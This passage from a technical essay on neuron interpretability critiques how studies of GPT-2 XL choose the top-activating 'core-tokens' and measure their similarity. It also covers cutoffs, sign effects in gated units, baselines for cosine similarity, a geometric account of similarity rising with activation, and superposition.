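The cutoff also affects the statistics that researchers calculate from the members alone. Pichat and colleagues, for example, study how a core-token's activation in one layer relates to its activation in the layer before. With only the top 100 tokens in the data, most of the range over which the two activations could vary together is missing.

Six invented tokens are enough to show the effect. In an earlier neuron their activations rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, from lowest to highest. In a later neuron the same tokens rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 4. The group mostly uses Spearman's rank correlation, which for n tokens without ties is

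ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a token's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. Now suppose we record only the three tokens that activate the later neuron most. Ranked among themselves, they have the order 1, 2, 3 in the later neuron and 3, 1, 2 in the earlier one. The squared differences again add up to 6, but with n = 3 the result is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. A strong positive relation has turned into a negative one, and nothing about the neurons has changed.

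For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation there is a formula for the expected loss. It assumes that the relation is linear, that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, and that the cut applies to one of the two variables. If the correlation over all tokens is r, the correlation among the selected tokens is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of the cut variable among the selected tokens, divided by its standard deviation among all tokens. If mean activations followed a normal distribution, u would be about 0.27 for the 100 core-tokens, which are the top 0.2 percent of the vocabulary. A correlation of 0.8 over the vocabulary would then shrink to 0.34 among the core-tokens, and a correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.16.

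Mean activations are probably near zero for most tokens, with a long tail of higher values, rather than normally distributed. If so, the top 100 could vary almost as much as the whole vocabulary, or even more, and the correlation would shrink little or might grow. The core-tokens alone aren't enough to check this, because calculating u also requires the activations of the other 50,157 tokens.

A weak correlation among core-tokens is poor evidence that the relation is weak in general, and a strong correlation may hold only among the tokens that activate the neuron most. Some questions can't be answered with any statistic on the core, such as what distinguishes members from non-members, because the data contain no non-members.

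### N2123, a neuron with two levels of activation

The choice of cutoff can greatly change how often a neuron counts as active. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, studied the 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens of encyclopedic text. The magnitude of neuron N2123's activation was above 0.1 at 70.9 percent of positions and above 1.0 at 11.3 percent.

N2123 appears to respond to most text under the lower cut, which makes it hardly worth describing as a category, but it looks like a specialist under the higher one. According to Balogh, it responds to word fragments and to places where the model "doesn't yet know what's happening", and complete content words inhibit it. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), an earlier paper by Balogh, reports that the same neuron is silent at 99.6 percent of the positions where the block behaves almost linearly and active at 80.7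 percent of those where it is highly nonlinear.

There is a good argument for the higher cut here. The activations of N2123 have two peaks, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5, and Balogh placed the cut at the lowest point between them. Results were similar for cuts anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5. The situation is the same as neuron A's, except that it involves occurrences rather than tokens. Two peaks also make averages harder to interpret. If a token had an activation of 0.3 at half its occurrences and 1.7 at the other half, its mean would be 1.0, a value the neuron seldom produces.

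Other neurons in the layer have very different breadths. At the 0.1 cutoff, N2928 is active at 91.4 percent of positions and seems to track lists, ordinals and other sequences, while N737 is active at 4.0 percent and marks paragraph boundaries. A top-100 list would hide this difference because it would show 100 tokens for each neuron.

A generous cut can also make unrelated neurons appear to share a large part of their extensions. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of positions where both neurons are active divided by the number where at least one is. Two neurons that are each active at 70.9 percent of positions, independently of each other, would have an index of 0.55 by chance. If each were active at 11.3 percent, the index would be 0.06.

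Balogh checked the layer's structure at six cuts from 0.01 to 1.0 and concluded that it was qualitatively the same at all of them. The check gives limited reassurance about a group of five neurons that includes N2123. Their Jaccard indices are at least 0.91 in the main analysis, but the check required only 0.45, and the highest index in a control with an untrained network was 0.53. Other controls are more convincing. The earlier paper reports that N2123's rate of strong activation drops by 94.3 percentage points as seven other neurons go from all silent to all active. The largest such difference in 1,000 trials with randomly chosen neurons was 53.5 points. These results all come from one small model and one collection of texts, and Balogh found no comparable structure in the earlier layers.

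### Percentile cuts in vision research

Researchers studying image models had faced the same problem years earlier. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which compared labelled regions of images with the regions where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5 percent. The label whose regions overlapped most with the neuron's became the neuron's description, and later methods kept the same threshold.

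La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that lowering the threshold made some kinds of label more common and others less common. They argued that an arbitrarily high threshold gives a partial view and could lead researchers to dismiss a network as uninterpretable when its lower activations have clear descriptions. They instead divided each neuron's non-zero activations into several ranges and described each range separately.

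Oikarinen and Weng had looked at the same issue in *CLIP-Dissect* by sampling images from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 percent for some of the most interpretable neurons. The descriptions fitted the top 0.1 percent quite well, but many images in the top 1 and 5 percent were only slightly related to them. Descriptions of colours and other simple properties continued to fit better than descriptions of objects and scenes.

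Some of the neurons may respond to other concepts at lower activations, but this result doesn't prove it. Oikarinen and Weng point out that their collection didn't have many images for each of the more complex concepts. If buses appear in 0.2 percent of the images, at least four out of five images in even a perfect bus detector's top 1 percent contain no bus. The two explanations can be told apart by looking at the activations themselves. A perfect detector's activations would drop sharply after the last bus, whereas those of a neuron with a broader category would decline gradually.

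A paper can state a cutoff and still report results that don't follow it. Dalal and colleagues tested their label "cross walk" on 47 new images and reported that 91.49 percent reached the cutoff of 8.72, with a median activation of 4.13. These figures can't both be true, because if more than half the images reached the cutoff, the median would be at least 8.72. The percentage would make more sense if it counted every image that activated the neuron at all.

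### Negative activations

All five rules, as written, take members from the top of the ranking. This is mostly harmless for GPT-2 because GELU never falls below about −0.17, so a negative activation has a much smaller effect than a positive activation of 2 or 3.

Even so, ignoring the sign can have odd consequences when the threshold is low. Balogh's rule applies a threshold of 0.1 to the absolute value of the activation. A weighted sum of −1 gives an output of −0.16 and counts as active, while sums of 0 and −3 give outputs of 0 and −0.004 and count as inactive. Every sum between about −1.5 and −0.25 counts as active. Negative outputs probably don't account for most of N2123's 70.9 percent, since GELU cannot produce −0.3 and the larger peak must therefore be positive.

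Many newer models use gated units, for which the sign matters much more. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve such models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Most of them use the formula of the Llama model that Davies studied, SiLU(g_j · x) × (u_j · x). Since the second factor can be any number, a strong activation can have either sign:

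| g_j · x | u_j · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.8 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are possible because SiLU, like GELU, is slightly negative for moderately negative sums. Gerstner and Schütze found clear cases in which this mattered, so treating SiLU as ReLU can be misleading.

The effect of a negative activation depends on the neuron's output weights. Gerstner and Schütze describe a hypothetical neuron for which g_j · x is high when the model predicts a verb, and u_j · x measures how far the current state points towards the word "review". When the model predicts a verb and the state already points towards "review", the activation is positive and the neuron strengthens that tendency. If the state instead points away from "review", the activation is negative and the neuron pushes the prediction further away from the word. A list of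 the most positively activating tokens would cover only the first case.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is also partly a matter of convention. If we reverse the signs of u_j and the output weights, the two changes cancel and the model computes exactly what it did before. But every activation of the neuron changes sign, so the bottom 100 tokens become the top 100. Two models that compute the same function could therefore have neurons with completely different core-tokens. This reversal isn't possible with GELU, because changing the sign of its input does not simply change the sign of its output.

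Averaging makes matters worse. A token with an activation of 11.8 in half its occurrences and −11.8 in the other half has a mean of 0 and would rank among the tokens that do not concern the neuron. One remedy is to average the two sides separately:

positive mean = average of max(a_j(i), 0)

negative mean = average of max(−a_j(i), 0)

The token in the example gets 5.9 on each side. Each neuron then has two rankings and two extensions, and some researchers now write a separate description for each sign. Applying the core-token method to a model like Llama would require a similar separation by sign. The results on GPT-2 XL don't show how the two extensions would relate to each other.

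### A narrow core or a wide extension

The main argument for a narrow core is that it is easier to interpret. The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are the most likely to share an obvious property, as with the top 0.1 percent of images in *CLIP-Dissect*. N2123 is likewise intelligible only if one ignores its frequent weak activations. A small core is also practical. A person can read 100 tokens, and the five sequences that Bills and his coauthors used for each description fit easily into a prompt.

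A clear description of the core can be mistaken for a description of the whole neuron. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that this happens with image models. They found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that inputs with lower activations are often very different from the top ones and can't be reliably predicted from them. They argue that a neuron is better described as a weighted combination of several concepts.

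Weak activations can matter this much when they are frequent. A neuron's output at a position is proportional to its activation, so its total output depends on how often each activation level occurs. As a rough calculation for N2123, suppose its activation is 1.7 at 11.3 percent of positions and 0.3 at another 59.6 percent. The strong activations contribute an average of 0.113 × 1.7, or 0.19, per position, and the weak ones contribute 0.596 × 0.3, or 0.18. By this measure, the weak activations that we would discard as background make up nearly half of the total output.

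Total output is a doubtful measure of importance, though. If a neuron adds nearly the same amount almost everywhere, that amount conveys little about any particular text, and the rest of the model may have adapted to it as a constant. In Balogh's experiments, the five neurons that include N2123 produced 54 percent of their group's output, but setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by just 0.2 percent. Removing ten other neurons, which produced 23 percent of the output, raised perplexity by 1.3 percent. These experiments compare different neurons, not levels of activation within one neuron, so they don't refute Oikarinen and Weng. But they do show that one has to measure how weak activations affect the model's predictions rather than infer it from their size and frequency.

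One could do this for GPT-2 XL by setting a neuron's activation to zero only where it lies between, say, 0 and 0.5, and then only where it is above 2. If the first intervention changed the predictions more, the top-100 list would be leaving out most of what the neuron contributes. If the first intervention barely changed them, the narrow core would be a fair summary. The result may well vary between neurons.

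For now, a narrow core is a reasonable place to look for a hypothesis about what a neuron responds to. A claim about the neuron's extension must also include the weaker members or give a reason for leaving them out. The studies by Pichat and colleagues support claims about core-tokens, but extending those claims to the categories that the core-tokens are supposed to represent requires a further assumption.

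### What a sensitivity check should report

No membership rule is clearly correct, so a study of extensions should repeat its analysis with several. A study based on the top 100 tokens could also try the top 25, 50, 200 and 400, as well as cuts at 25, 50 and 75 percent of each neuron's maximum activation. It should report the size of the effect at each cut, so that readers can see whether the finding changes. Few people would call a correlation robust if it fell from 0.6 to 0.1, even though it would still be positive. Overlap between the lists is of little interest, because a shorter list from the same ranking is always contained in a longer one.

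Reporting two numbers for each neuron alongside the main finding would help a great deal. The first is the hundredth token's mean activation as a share of the maximum, which is the alpha that the rank implies. The second is the number of tokens whose mean activation is above half the maximum. If most neurons had between 80 and 120 such tokens, the choice of 100 would be a good approximation. If the counts ranged from 3 to 5,000, readers would want to know whether the finding holds for both narrow and broad neurons.

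Researchers should also explain how they chose the cut. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* usually sets its fraction separately for each measure of quality, using the value that works best on a small set of neurons set aside for this. This is sound as long as the final evaluation uses other neurons. Trying several cuts on the neurons used for the final evaluation and reporting the best one would overstate the result.

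Finally, each cut needs its own control, since chance produces different results for small and large extensions. For similarity between members, the control could be random sets of tokens with the same size and similar frequencies. For overlap between neurons, it could be the overlap expected between independent neurons of the same breadth. An untrained copy of the model, such as the one Balogh used, can show which patterns come from the architecture and the membership rule. Studies of gated models should report all of these figures separately for positive and negative activations.

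## How alike the strongly activating tokens are

Members of a category usually resemble each other, so if a neuron's core-tokens form a category, two tokens that belong to it to the same degree might also have similar meanings. Pichat and colleagues examined this in October 2024 for the 12,800 neurons in layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL, and returned to the same data in November. They compared mean activation, which they used to measure category membership, with the cosine similarity of the tokens' embeddings.

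The question comes from psychology, where critics of prototype theory, such as Rips, objected that likeness is too unstable a basis for category membership because it depends on the respects in which people compare things. The question is easier to test in a language model, where likeness and membership are both numbers, but the answer still depends on whether cosine similarity captures the respects that affect the neuron's activation.

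### Neighbours in the ranking

For each neuron, Pichat and colleagues calculated the similarity between each core-token and the next one in the ranking. If a core contained only "Monday", "Tuesday", "week" and "calendar", in that order, they would compare "Monday" with "Tuesday", "Tuesday" with "week", and "week" with "calendar", but not "Monday" with "week". In a full core, this covers 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

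They did this with GPT-2 XL's own embeddings and repeated it with three text-embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector for uses such as search. The table shows the average similarity in each system, with the average standard deviation within a neuron in brackets:

| Source of the embeddings | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.38 (0.16) | 0.42 (0.16) |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 (Alibaba) | 0.57 (0.08) | 0.59 (0.09) |
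| mxbai-embed-large-v1 (Mixedbread) | 0.54 (0.07) | 0.56 (0.09) |
| UAE-Large-V1 (WhereIsAI) | 0.53 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.09) |

Pichat and colleagues trusted the GPT-2 XL figures most. The core-tokens are entries in that model's vocabulary, and the other three models divide text into tokens differently.

In examples from their appendix, the most similar neighbours are often two versions of the same word, such as "Like" with and without a space before it (0.96) or "listened" and "listen" (0.95). "Roberto" and "Juan" have a similarity of 0.75, while "My" and "Nebraska", neighbours in the core of layer 0, neuron 0, have a similarity below 0.24. In an average neuron of layer 0, the most similar pair has a similarity of 0.82 and the least similar pair 0.06.

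Pichat and colleagues describe averages of 0.38 and 0.42 as low on a scale from 0 to 1. They support this with a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected under the null hypothesis that half of the neurons have an average below 0.5 and half above. But nothing about embeddings makes 0.5 a neutral point, so rejecting this hypothesis doesn't establish that core-tokens are unlike each other.

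### The similarity of random tokens

The natural baseline for the 0.38 is the average similarity between random pairs of tokens from the same vocabulary. Real embeddings tend to share a common direction, so even unrelated tokens have a positive similarity. A similarity of 0.38 would be far more unusual if the vectors pointed in purely random directions in 1,600 dimensions, because their similarities would then average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√1600, or 0.025. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) reported an average of roughly 0.6 between random words in the middle layers of the smallest GPT-2 model, and almost 1 in its last layer. Those figures describe the model's internal states while it reads a text. The comparison with core-tokens requires the average for the embeddings themselves, which neither paper by Pichat and colleagues gives.

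Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calculated the similarity of every pair of input embeddings in several models. The average was 0.270 for GPT-2 small (standard deviation 0.054) and 0.309 for GPT-2 medium (standard deviation 0.047). Luisto did not include GPT-2 XL. If its embeddings were like those of GPT-2 medium, neighbouring core-tokens would be modestly more alike than random tokens, by about 0.07 in layer 0 and 0.11 in layer 1.

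The figures for the smaller models may not carry over to the larger ones. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found little shared direction at the start of GPT-2 large and XL, although it grew over the first few layers. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) compared the final internal states for the tokens of one sentence. Similarities between tokens were above 0.90 in GPT-2 small and medium, but the states pointed in much more varied directions in large and XL. Both comparisons concern internal states, so they are only indirect evidence about the embeddings.

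The least similar pair of core-tokens in an average neuron has a similarity of 0.06, which is more than five standard deviations below the average for random pairs in GPT-2 medium. Such a pair would be strange in an average set of 99, unless core-tokens were often less alike than random tokens. More likely, random pairs in GPT-2 XL have a lower average similarity than those in GPT-2 medium, or vary more. If their average were 0.1, the core-tokens' 0.38 would indicate a strong likeness, and calling it low would be badly misleading. Calculating the actual average requires only the published embeddings and a few minutes of computing time.

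A baseline exists for one of the other embedding systems, gte-large-en-v1.5. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) passed each token in the model's vocabulary through the model as if it were a sentence and compared the resulting vectors. Random pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.539, with a standard deviation of 0.065. The core-tokens' averages of 0.57 and 0.59 are only half to four-fifths of a standard deviation higher. The comparison is approximate, because Chen and colleagues used that model's own vocabulary instead of GPT-2's, but it shows that a raw cosine means little without a baseline.

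A fair baseline should also match the core-tokens in frequency. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that words with similar frequency ranks move closer together during training. A core made up mostly of rare tokens could therefore look coherent simply because its tokens are rare. Frequency can also make tokens look less alike than they are. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine similarity in BERT underestimates the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgments.

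Subtracting the average embedding from every embedding before calculating the cosine removes the shared direction. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8. Their average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The original similarity came entirely from the shared direction. According to *IsoScore* (2021), this step makes any set of vectors look evenly spread on average, so the result can't show how evenly spread they were originally, but this isn't a problem when comparing core-tokens with other tokens.

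Even after centring, a few dimensions may have too much influence on the similarities. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small number of "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between any two tokens in the transformer models it examined. If GPT-2 XL's embeddings have such dimensions, the similarities could mostly reflect those few, while a neuron's weights might give more importance to others. Repeating the analysis after rescaling each dimension to the same variance would show whether this matters.

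### Very dissimilar neighbours

Pichat and colleagues also looked for breaks in the ranking, which they call categorical discontinuity, where a token has almost nothing in common with the next. In one neuron's ranking, "Library" is next to "kinderg" (presumably the beginning of "kindergarten"), which is next to "menu". In another, "cogn" is next to "Eleanor".

Their first test counted statistical outliers. Under the usual rule, a pair is a low outlier if its similarity is below the first quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. They found about 0.15 such pairs per neuron in both layers, and they call the phenomenon marginal on this measure. That is fewer than in a normal distribution, where 0.35 percent of values, or about 0.34 out of 99, are low outliers.

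Their second test was more generous. They counted a pair as very dissimilar if it fell within the lowest 10 percent of the neuron's range, that is, if

similarity < minimum + 0.1 × (maximum − minimum)

In layer 0 the average cutoff was about 0.14. They report that 5.06 percent of pairs fell below the cutoff in layer 0, and 5.17 percent in layer 1. They compared these figures with a null hypothesis that 1 percent of pairs would be very dissimilar. They meant this to represent such pairs being almost absent, as they would expect if tokens with similar activations had similar meanings.

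The comparison can't fail, because a neuron's least similar pair is always below that neuron's own cut. Every neuron therefore has at least one "very dissimilar" pair out of 99, or slightly more than 1 percent, even if all 99 similarities lie between 0.90 and 0.95. The published test statistics, 1,064 and 1,125, also match a calculation that treats the two percentages as shares of 6,400 neurons, although the percentages describe pairs.

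The share of very dissimilar pairs, 5 percent, is roughly what one would expect from ordinary variation. A normal distribution with an average of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.16 would have about 6 percent of its values below 0.14, so these pairs don't need a separate explanation.

Some of the most extreme pairs may also reflect the tokenizer more than the neuron. Neuron 16 of layer 0, which has singular verbs in its core, has ten low outliers, and all ten contain a fragment of a word, such as "behaves" with "adop", "interven" with "opens", and "convin" with "begins". If these fragments are beginnings of verbs, the neuron's category may be quite uniform even though the embeddings are far apart. Successive pairs also overlap, so one unusual token can produce two outliers. "Overwhel", "convin" and "retrie" each appear twice among the ten.

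### Tokens with equal activation

Many neighbours in the ranking have the same mean activation to two decimal places. These tied tokens are often not among the most similar in the core, though Pichat and colleagues reasoned that they should be if similarity depended closely on activation. In neuron 113 of layer 1, for example, "alcohol" is tied with "sweets", "tobacco" with "Croatia" and "Denmark" with "vanilla". Pichat and colleagues call this lack of similarity categorical inhomogeneity.

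To measure it, they subtracted the similarity of a neuron's tied pairs from that of its most similar pair. The average gap was 0.44 in layer 0 and 0.46 in layer 1. The gap was larger than the first quartile of the neuron's similarities for 81 percent of neurons in layer 0 and 79 percent in layer 1. Their null hypothesis was a split of 25 to 75 percent, because a quarter of all similarities lie below the first quartile.

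But comparing the gap with the first quartile has no clear meaning, because the gap is a difference between two similarities and the quartile is a level of similarity. In an average neuron of layer 0, a pair with the average similarity of 0.38 has a gap of 0.82 − 0.38 = 0.44, well above the first quartile of 0.27, whether or not its tokens are tied. In gte-large-en-v1.5, the same calculation gives 0.88 − 0.57 = 0.31, well below the first quartile of 0.52. Adding 0.25 to every similarity in GPT-2 XL would leave all the gaps unchanged but raise the quartile to 0.52, which would reverse the result. This apparently happened in the other three embedding systems, where between 3 and 22 percent of neurons had a gap above the quartile.

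In another test, the average similarity of the tied pairs was below the third quartile in every neuron. A random half of the pairs would normally give the same result, because the average of a large group of pairs is seldom in the top quarter.

Tied tokens are about as alike as other neighbours. Tied pairs had an average similarity of 0.375 in layer 0 and 0.406 in layer 1, compared with 0.38 and 0.42 for all neighbouring pairs. The small difference in layer 1 may arise because ties are more common near the bottom of the core, where activations are crowded together. In layer 1, neuron 0, about three quarters of the listed ties have activations between 0.51 and 0.69, and the rest are spread out up to 1.2.

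Pichat and colleagues conclude that, overall, closeness in activation and closeness in meaning tend to be independent. But the study compares only neighbours in the ranking, which always have nearly the same activation. The conclusion also requires a comparison with tokens that are far apart in the ranking. If tokens fifty places apart had an average similarity of 0.20, closeness in activation would matter a great deal, whereas an average of 0.38 would mean that it did not matter at all. Comparing the neighbours with the other 4,851 pairs in each core would settle the question.

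The October study shows that neighbouring tokens in a list of core-tokens can have very different embeddings, even when their activations are equal. It would therefore be a mistake to read a neuron's ranking as a smooth progression from central to marginal members.

### Similarity rises with activation

In November, Pichat and colleagues asked whether the similarity between neighbouring core-tokens changes along the ranking. They averaged the similarities at each rank over all neurons in a layer. Counting from the least activating core-token, the average hardly changed over the first 40 ranks, rose faster up to rank 80 and then rose steeply. It reached about 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1 for the most activating core-tokens. They call this increase categorical convergence.

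The dissimilar pairs followed the same pattern. Pichat and colleagues divided each neuron's pairs into quarters by activation and counted how many of the low outliers, and of the pairs below the 10 percent cut, fell into each quarter:

| Activation | Outliers, layer 0 | Outliers, layer 1 | Below cut, layer 0 | Below cut, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 34% | 33% | 28% | 29% |
| Second quarter | 30% | 29% | 28% | 27% |
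| Third quarter | 23% | 22% | 25% | 24% |
| Highest quarter | 14% | 16% | 19% | 20% |

The outliers show the clearer decline, but they make up only 1,057 of the 633,600 pairs in layer 0. The other two columns each cover more than 32,000 pairs.

This time an equal split is a sensible null hypothesis, because each quarter should contain about 25 percent of the dissimilar pairs if likeness had nothing to do with activation. Under the usual assumptions, the observed decline is far too large to be due to chance. Those assumptions don't quite hold, since neighbouring pairs share a token and the same token can be in the core of many neurons, so the published p-values are probably too small. One could avoid part of the problem by shuffling the order of each core many times and recalculating the results, which would also provide the missing figure for core-tokens that are not neighbours.

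The relation is much weaker within single neurons than in the averaged curve. Pichat and colleagues fitted a straight line to each neuron's 99 pairs. The slope was positive in 80 percent of neurons in layer 0 and 85 percent in layer 1, but the fit was statistically significant in only 34 and 45 percent. For each increase of 1 in activation, similarity rose by an average of 0.06 in layer 0 and 0.04 in layer 1, while the similarities within a neuron had a standard deviation of 0.16. Spearman's rank correlation averaged 0.10 in layer 0 and 0.13 in layer 1.

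The share of significant results is low, but the relation may also exist in the other neurons. With 99 pairs, a rank correlation has to be about 0.2 to be significant, and the average correlation is below that. If there were no relation at all, only about 5 percent of neurons should have a significant fit, and rising and falling lines should be equally common. The results fit a weak tendency for similarity to rise with activation. This tendency varies considerably between neurons, and in 15 to 20 percent of them similarity falls or stays flat.

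Pichat and colleagues also compared the 21 pairs with the highest activations in each neuron to the 21 with the lowest. The average similarity was 0.417 for the highest and 0.364 for the lowest in layer 0, and 0.459 and 0.393 in layer 1. The highest pairs were more alike in 76 percent of neurons in layer 0 and 82 percent in layer 1. The size of this difference again depends on the baseline. In gte-large-en-v1.5, the layer 0 averages were 0.596 and 0.561. If random pairs have a similarity of 0.539, as Chen and colleagues found, the similarity above chance is 0.057 for the highest pairs, more than double the 0.022 for the lowest.

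They expected a much stronger contrast between core-tokens and tokens outside the core, but they didn't test it. That comparison would have been more useful than any of the tests within the core, because it would show whether the tokens that activate a neuron are more alike than those that don't, which is the main question about a supposed category.

The steepness of the curve at the top also calls for some caution. Pichat and colleagues describe the curve as exponential and suggest a formula in which similarity grows exponentially with activation, but they plot similarity against rank. Activations tend to lie further apart near the top of a ranking, so the top twenty ranks can cover a much wider interval of activation than the bottom twenty. A steady increase with activation could therefore look like a sudden rise when plotted by rank.

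Part of the rise may also come from different versions of the same word. A neuron that responds strongly to "management" will probably also respond strongly to "Management", and the two are neighbours with high activations in layer 1, neuron 2. If such pairs had a similarity of 0.90 and all others averaged 0.38, about one pair in five would have to be of this kind to raise the average to 0.48, which doesn't seem implausible for the top few ranks. Removing variants that differ only in spaces, capitals or endings would show how much of the rise comes from different words with related meanings.

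### A geometric explanation

A geometric argument, which Pichat and colleagues don't make, could explain both findings. A neuron's weights form a vector, and a token tends to activate the neuron more strongly if its embedding points in a similar direction. If two embeddings both point almost exactly along the weights, they must also point in nearly the same direction as each other, while embeddings only loosely aligned with the weights can differ in many ways.

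To make this precise, let w be the neuron's weight vector and a and b the embeddings of two tokens, all scaled to length 1. Suppose both embeddings have the cosine c with w. Each can then be split into a part along w and a remainder at right angles to it:

a = c·w + √(1 − c²)·p

b = c·w + √(1 − c²)·q

Here p and q are vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to w. When we multiply a and b, the products of w with p and q are zero, which leaves

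a·b = c² + (1 − c²)(p·q)

The cosine p·q can't be less than −1, so the similarity of the two tokens is at least

c² − (1 − c²) = 2c² − 1

If the remainders are uncorrelated, p·q is zero on average and the expected similarity is c². For different values of c, this gives:

| Cosine with the weights (c) | Lowest possible similarity (2c² − 1) | Similarity with uncorrelated remainders (c²) |
|---|---|---|
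| 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

At c = 0.3, two tokens can activate the neuron equally and still point in almost opposite directions. Equal activation fixes only the component of each embedding along w, and the rest makes up 91 percent of the embedding's squared length. This would explain why tied tokens are often no more alike than other neighbours. Expected similarity rises with c, and does so faster as c grows, which would explain the convergence at the top of the ranking.

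The numbers are at least of the right order. Because embeddings share a common direction, the remainders are probably correlated. If p·q averaged 0.3, the expected similarity would be 0.3 + 0.7c². This is 0.38 at c = 0.34 and 0.48 at c = 0.51, so c would have to increase by half between a typical core-token and the most activating ones. The activations of the tied core-tokens of layer 0, neuron 0 range from 1.63 to 2.45, also an increase of half. This is only a plausibility check, because 0.3 is a guess and activation isn't exactly proportional to c.

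The argument leaves out position embeddings, attention, layer normalization, the bias and GELU. It also assumes that each token has the same direction in every context. Embeddings differ in length, so a long embedding with a small c could contribute more than a short one with a large c.

Pichat and colleagues found somewhat more convergence in layer 1 than in layer 0, at least in GPT-2 XL's embeddings. The geometric argument doesn't explain this. The first layer has already changed the input to layer 1's neurons, so the connection between embedding and activation should be looser there, and one might expect less convergence. Neurons in layer 1 might be better aligned with the embeddings of related words, or their cores might contain more variants of the same word.

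A direct test for layer 0 would be to calculate c for every core-token from OpenAI's published weights, including the layer normalization scale. If c² predicted the similarity of neighbours well, alignment with the weights would explain most of the convergence. If pairs with the same c were still more alike at higher activations, something else would have to contribute.

Pichat and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which a neuron's category combines several sub-dimensions from neurons in the previous layer. A token with a moderate activation belongs to one of them, and its neighbour in the ranking may belong to another. A token with a very high activation belongs to several at once, and few meanings fit all of them, so the strongest tokens resemble each other. The November paper also describes these tokens as close to the neuron's prototype, an imaginary token that would maximize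 the weighted sum. For inputs of a fixed length, that token points exactly along w, so this part of their account is close to the geometric one.

The geometric argument explains convergence without sub-dimensions but doesn't rule them out, since convergence would be expected either way. The result still isn't trivial, because c has to be large enough to produce a noticeable rise in similarity. If embeddings were evenly spread over 1,600 dimensions, the top 100 tokens for a randomly chosen direction would have cosines of only about 0.07 to 0.11 with it. The expected similarity would then rise by less than 0.01 from the bottom of the core to the top, about a tenth of the rise Pichat and colleagues observed in layer 0.

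Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so one would have to repeat this with random directions in GPT-2 XL's own embedding space. If the rise were much smaller than in the trained neurons, that would indicate that training had aligned the neurons' weights with groups of related tokens. If it were similar, we would learn from the convergence how the embeddings are arranged, but very little about the neurons.

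## Several groups of tokens within one neuron

The tokens that activate a neuron often fall into groups with no obvious connection. For example, half might be names of animals and the other half French words. Researchers have proposed versions of three explanations, but we can't tell from the list alone which one applies. The model may have too few neurons to use a separate one for each group. The two groups may activate the neuron to different degrees, which would let later layers distinguish them. Or the neuron may add up several properties, in which case French names of animals should activate it most.

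### Superposition

A feature is any property of the text that a model represents, such as being about dogs. Under superposition, a model stores more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons to represent each feature, so each neuron belongs to several combinations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) is the paper most closely associated with this idea.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the model needs six features. It can give each feature a different pair of neurons:

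| Feature | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| dogs | 1 and 2 |
| democracy | 1 and 3 |
| French | 1 and 4 |
| rain | 2 and 3 |
| chess | 2 and 4 |
| money | 3 and 4 |

If the text is about dogs, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). A later layer can check for a feature by adding the activations of its two neurons, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. For dogs this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For democracy it gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the other four features also give 0.

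The scheme fails when features coincide. A text about dogs and money produces the activations (1, 1, 1, 1), which make all six features seem present. But if each feature occurs independently at 1 percent of positions, a feature that is present coincides with another only about 5 percent of the time. The model can represent two extra features but makes occasional errors, and this trade-off improves as the features become rarer.

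Neuron 1 in this example would have core-tokens related to dogs, democracy and French. Studying this neuron alone would not explain the grouping, so one would have to look at the other neurons as well. Real combinations are less tidy, but the features' directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, and a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for far more than 1,600 such directions.

A neuron can have several meanings without superposition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Victor Lecomte and coauthors in which such neurons arose from the random starting weights, even though the model had enough neurons for all its features. Superposition also doesn't predict how a neuron's tokens will be ordered. All three features of neuron 1 activate it equally here, but a model could also give one of them more weight.

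### Different meanings at different activations

Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* gives an early example of a neuron that responds to different things at different activation levels. Neuron 136, in one of the last layers of the image classifier ResNet-50, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Anyone who looked only at the top images would miss the dogs. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most, out of 50,000, accounted for only 1.5 percent of its effect on the classifier's accuracy and loss.

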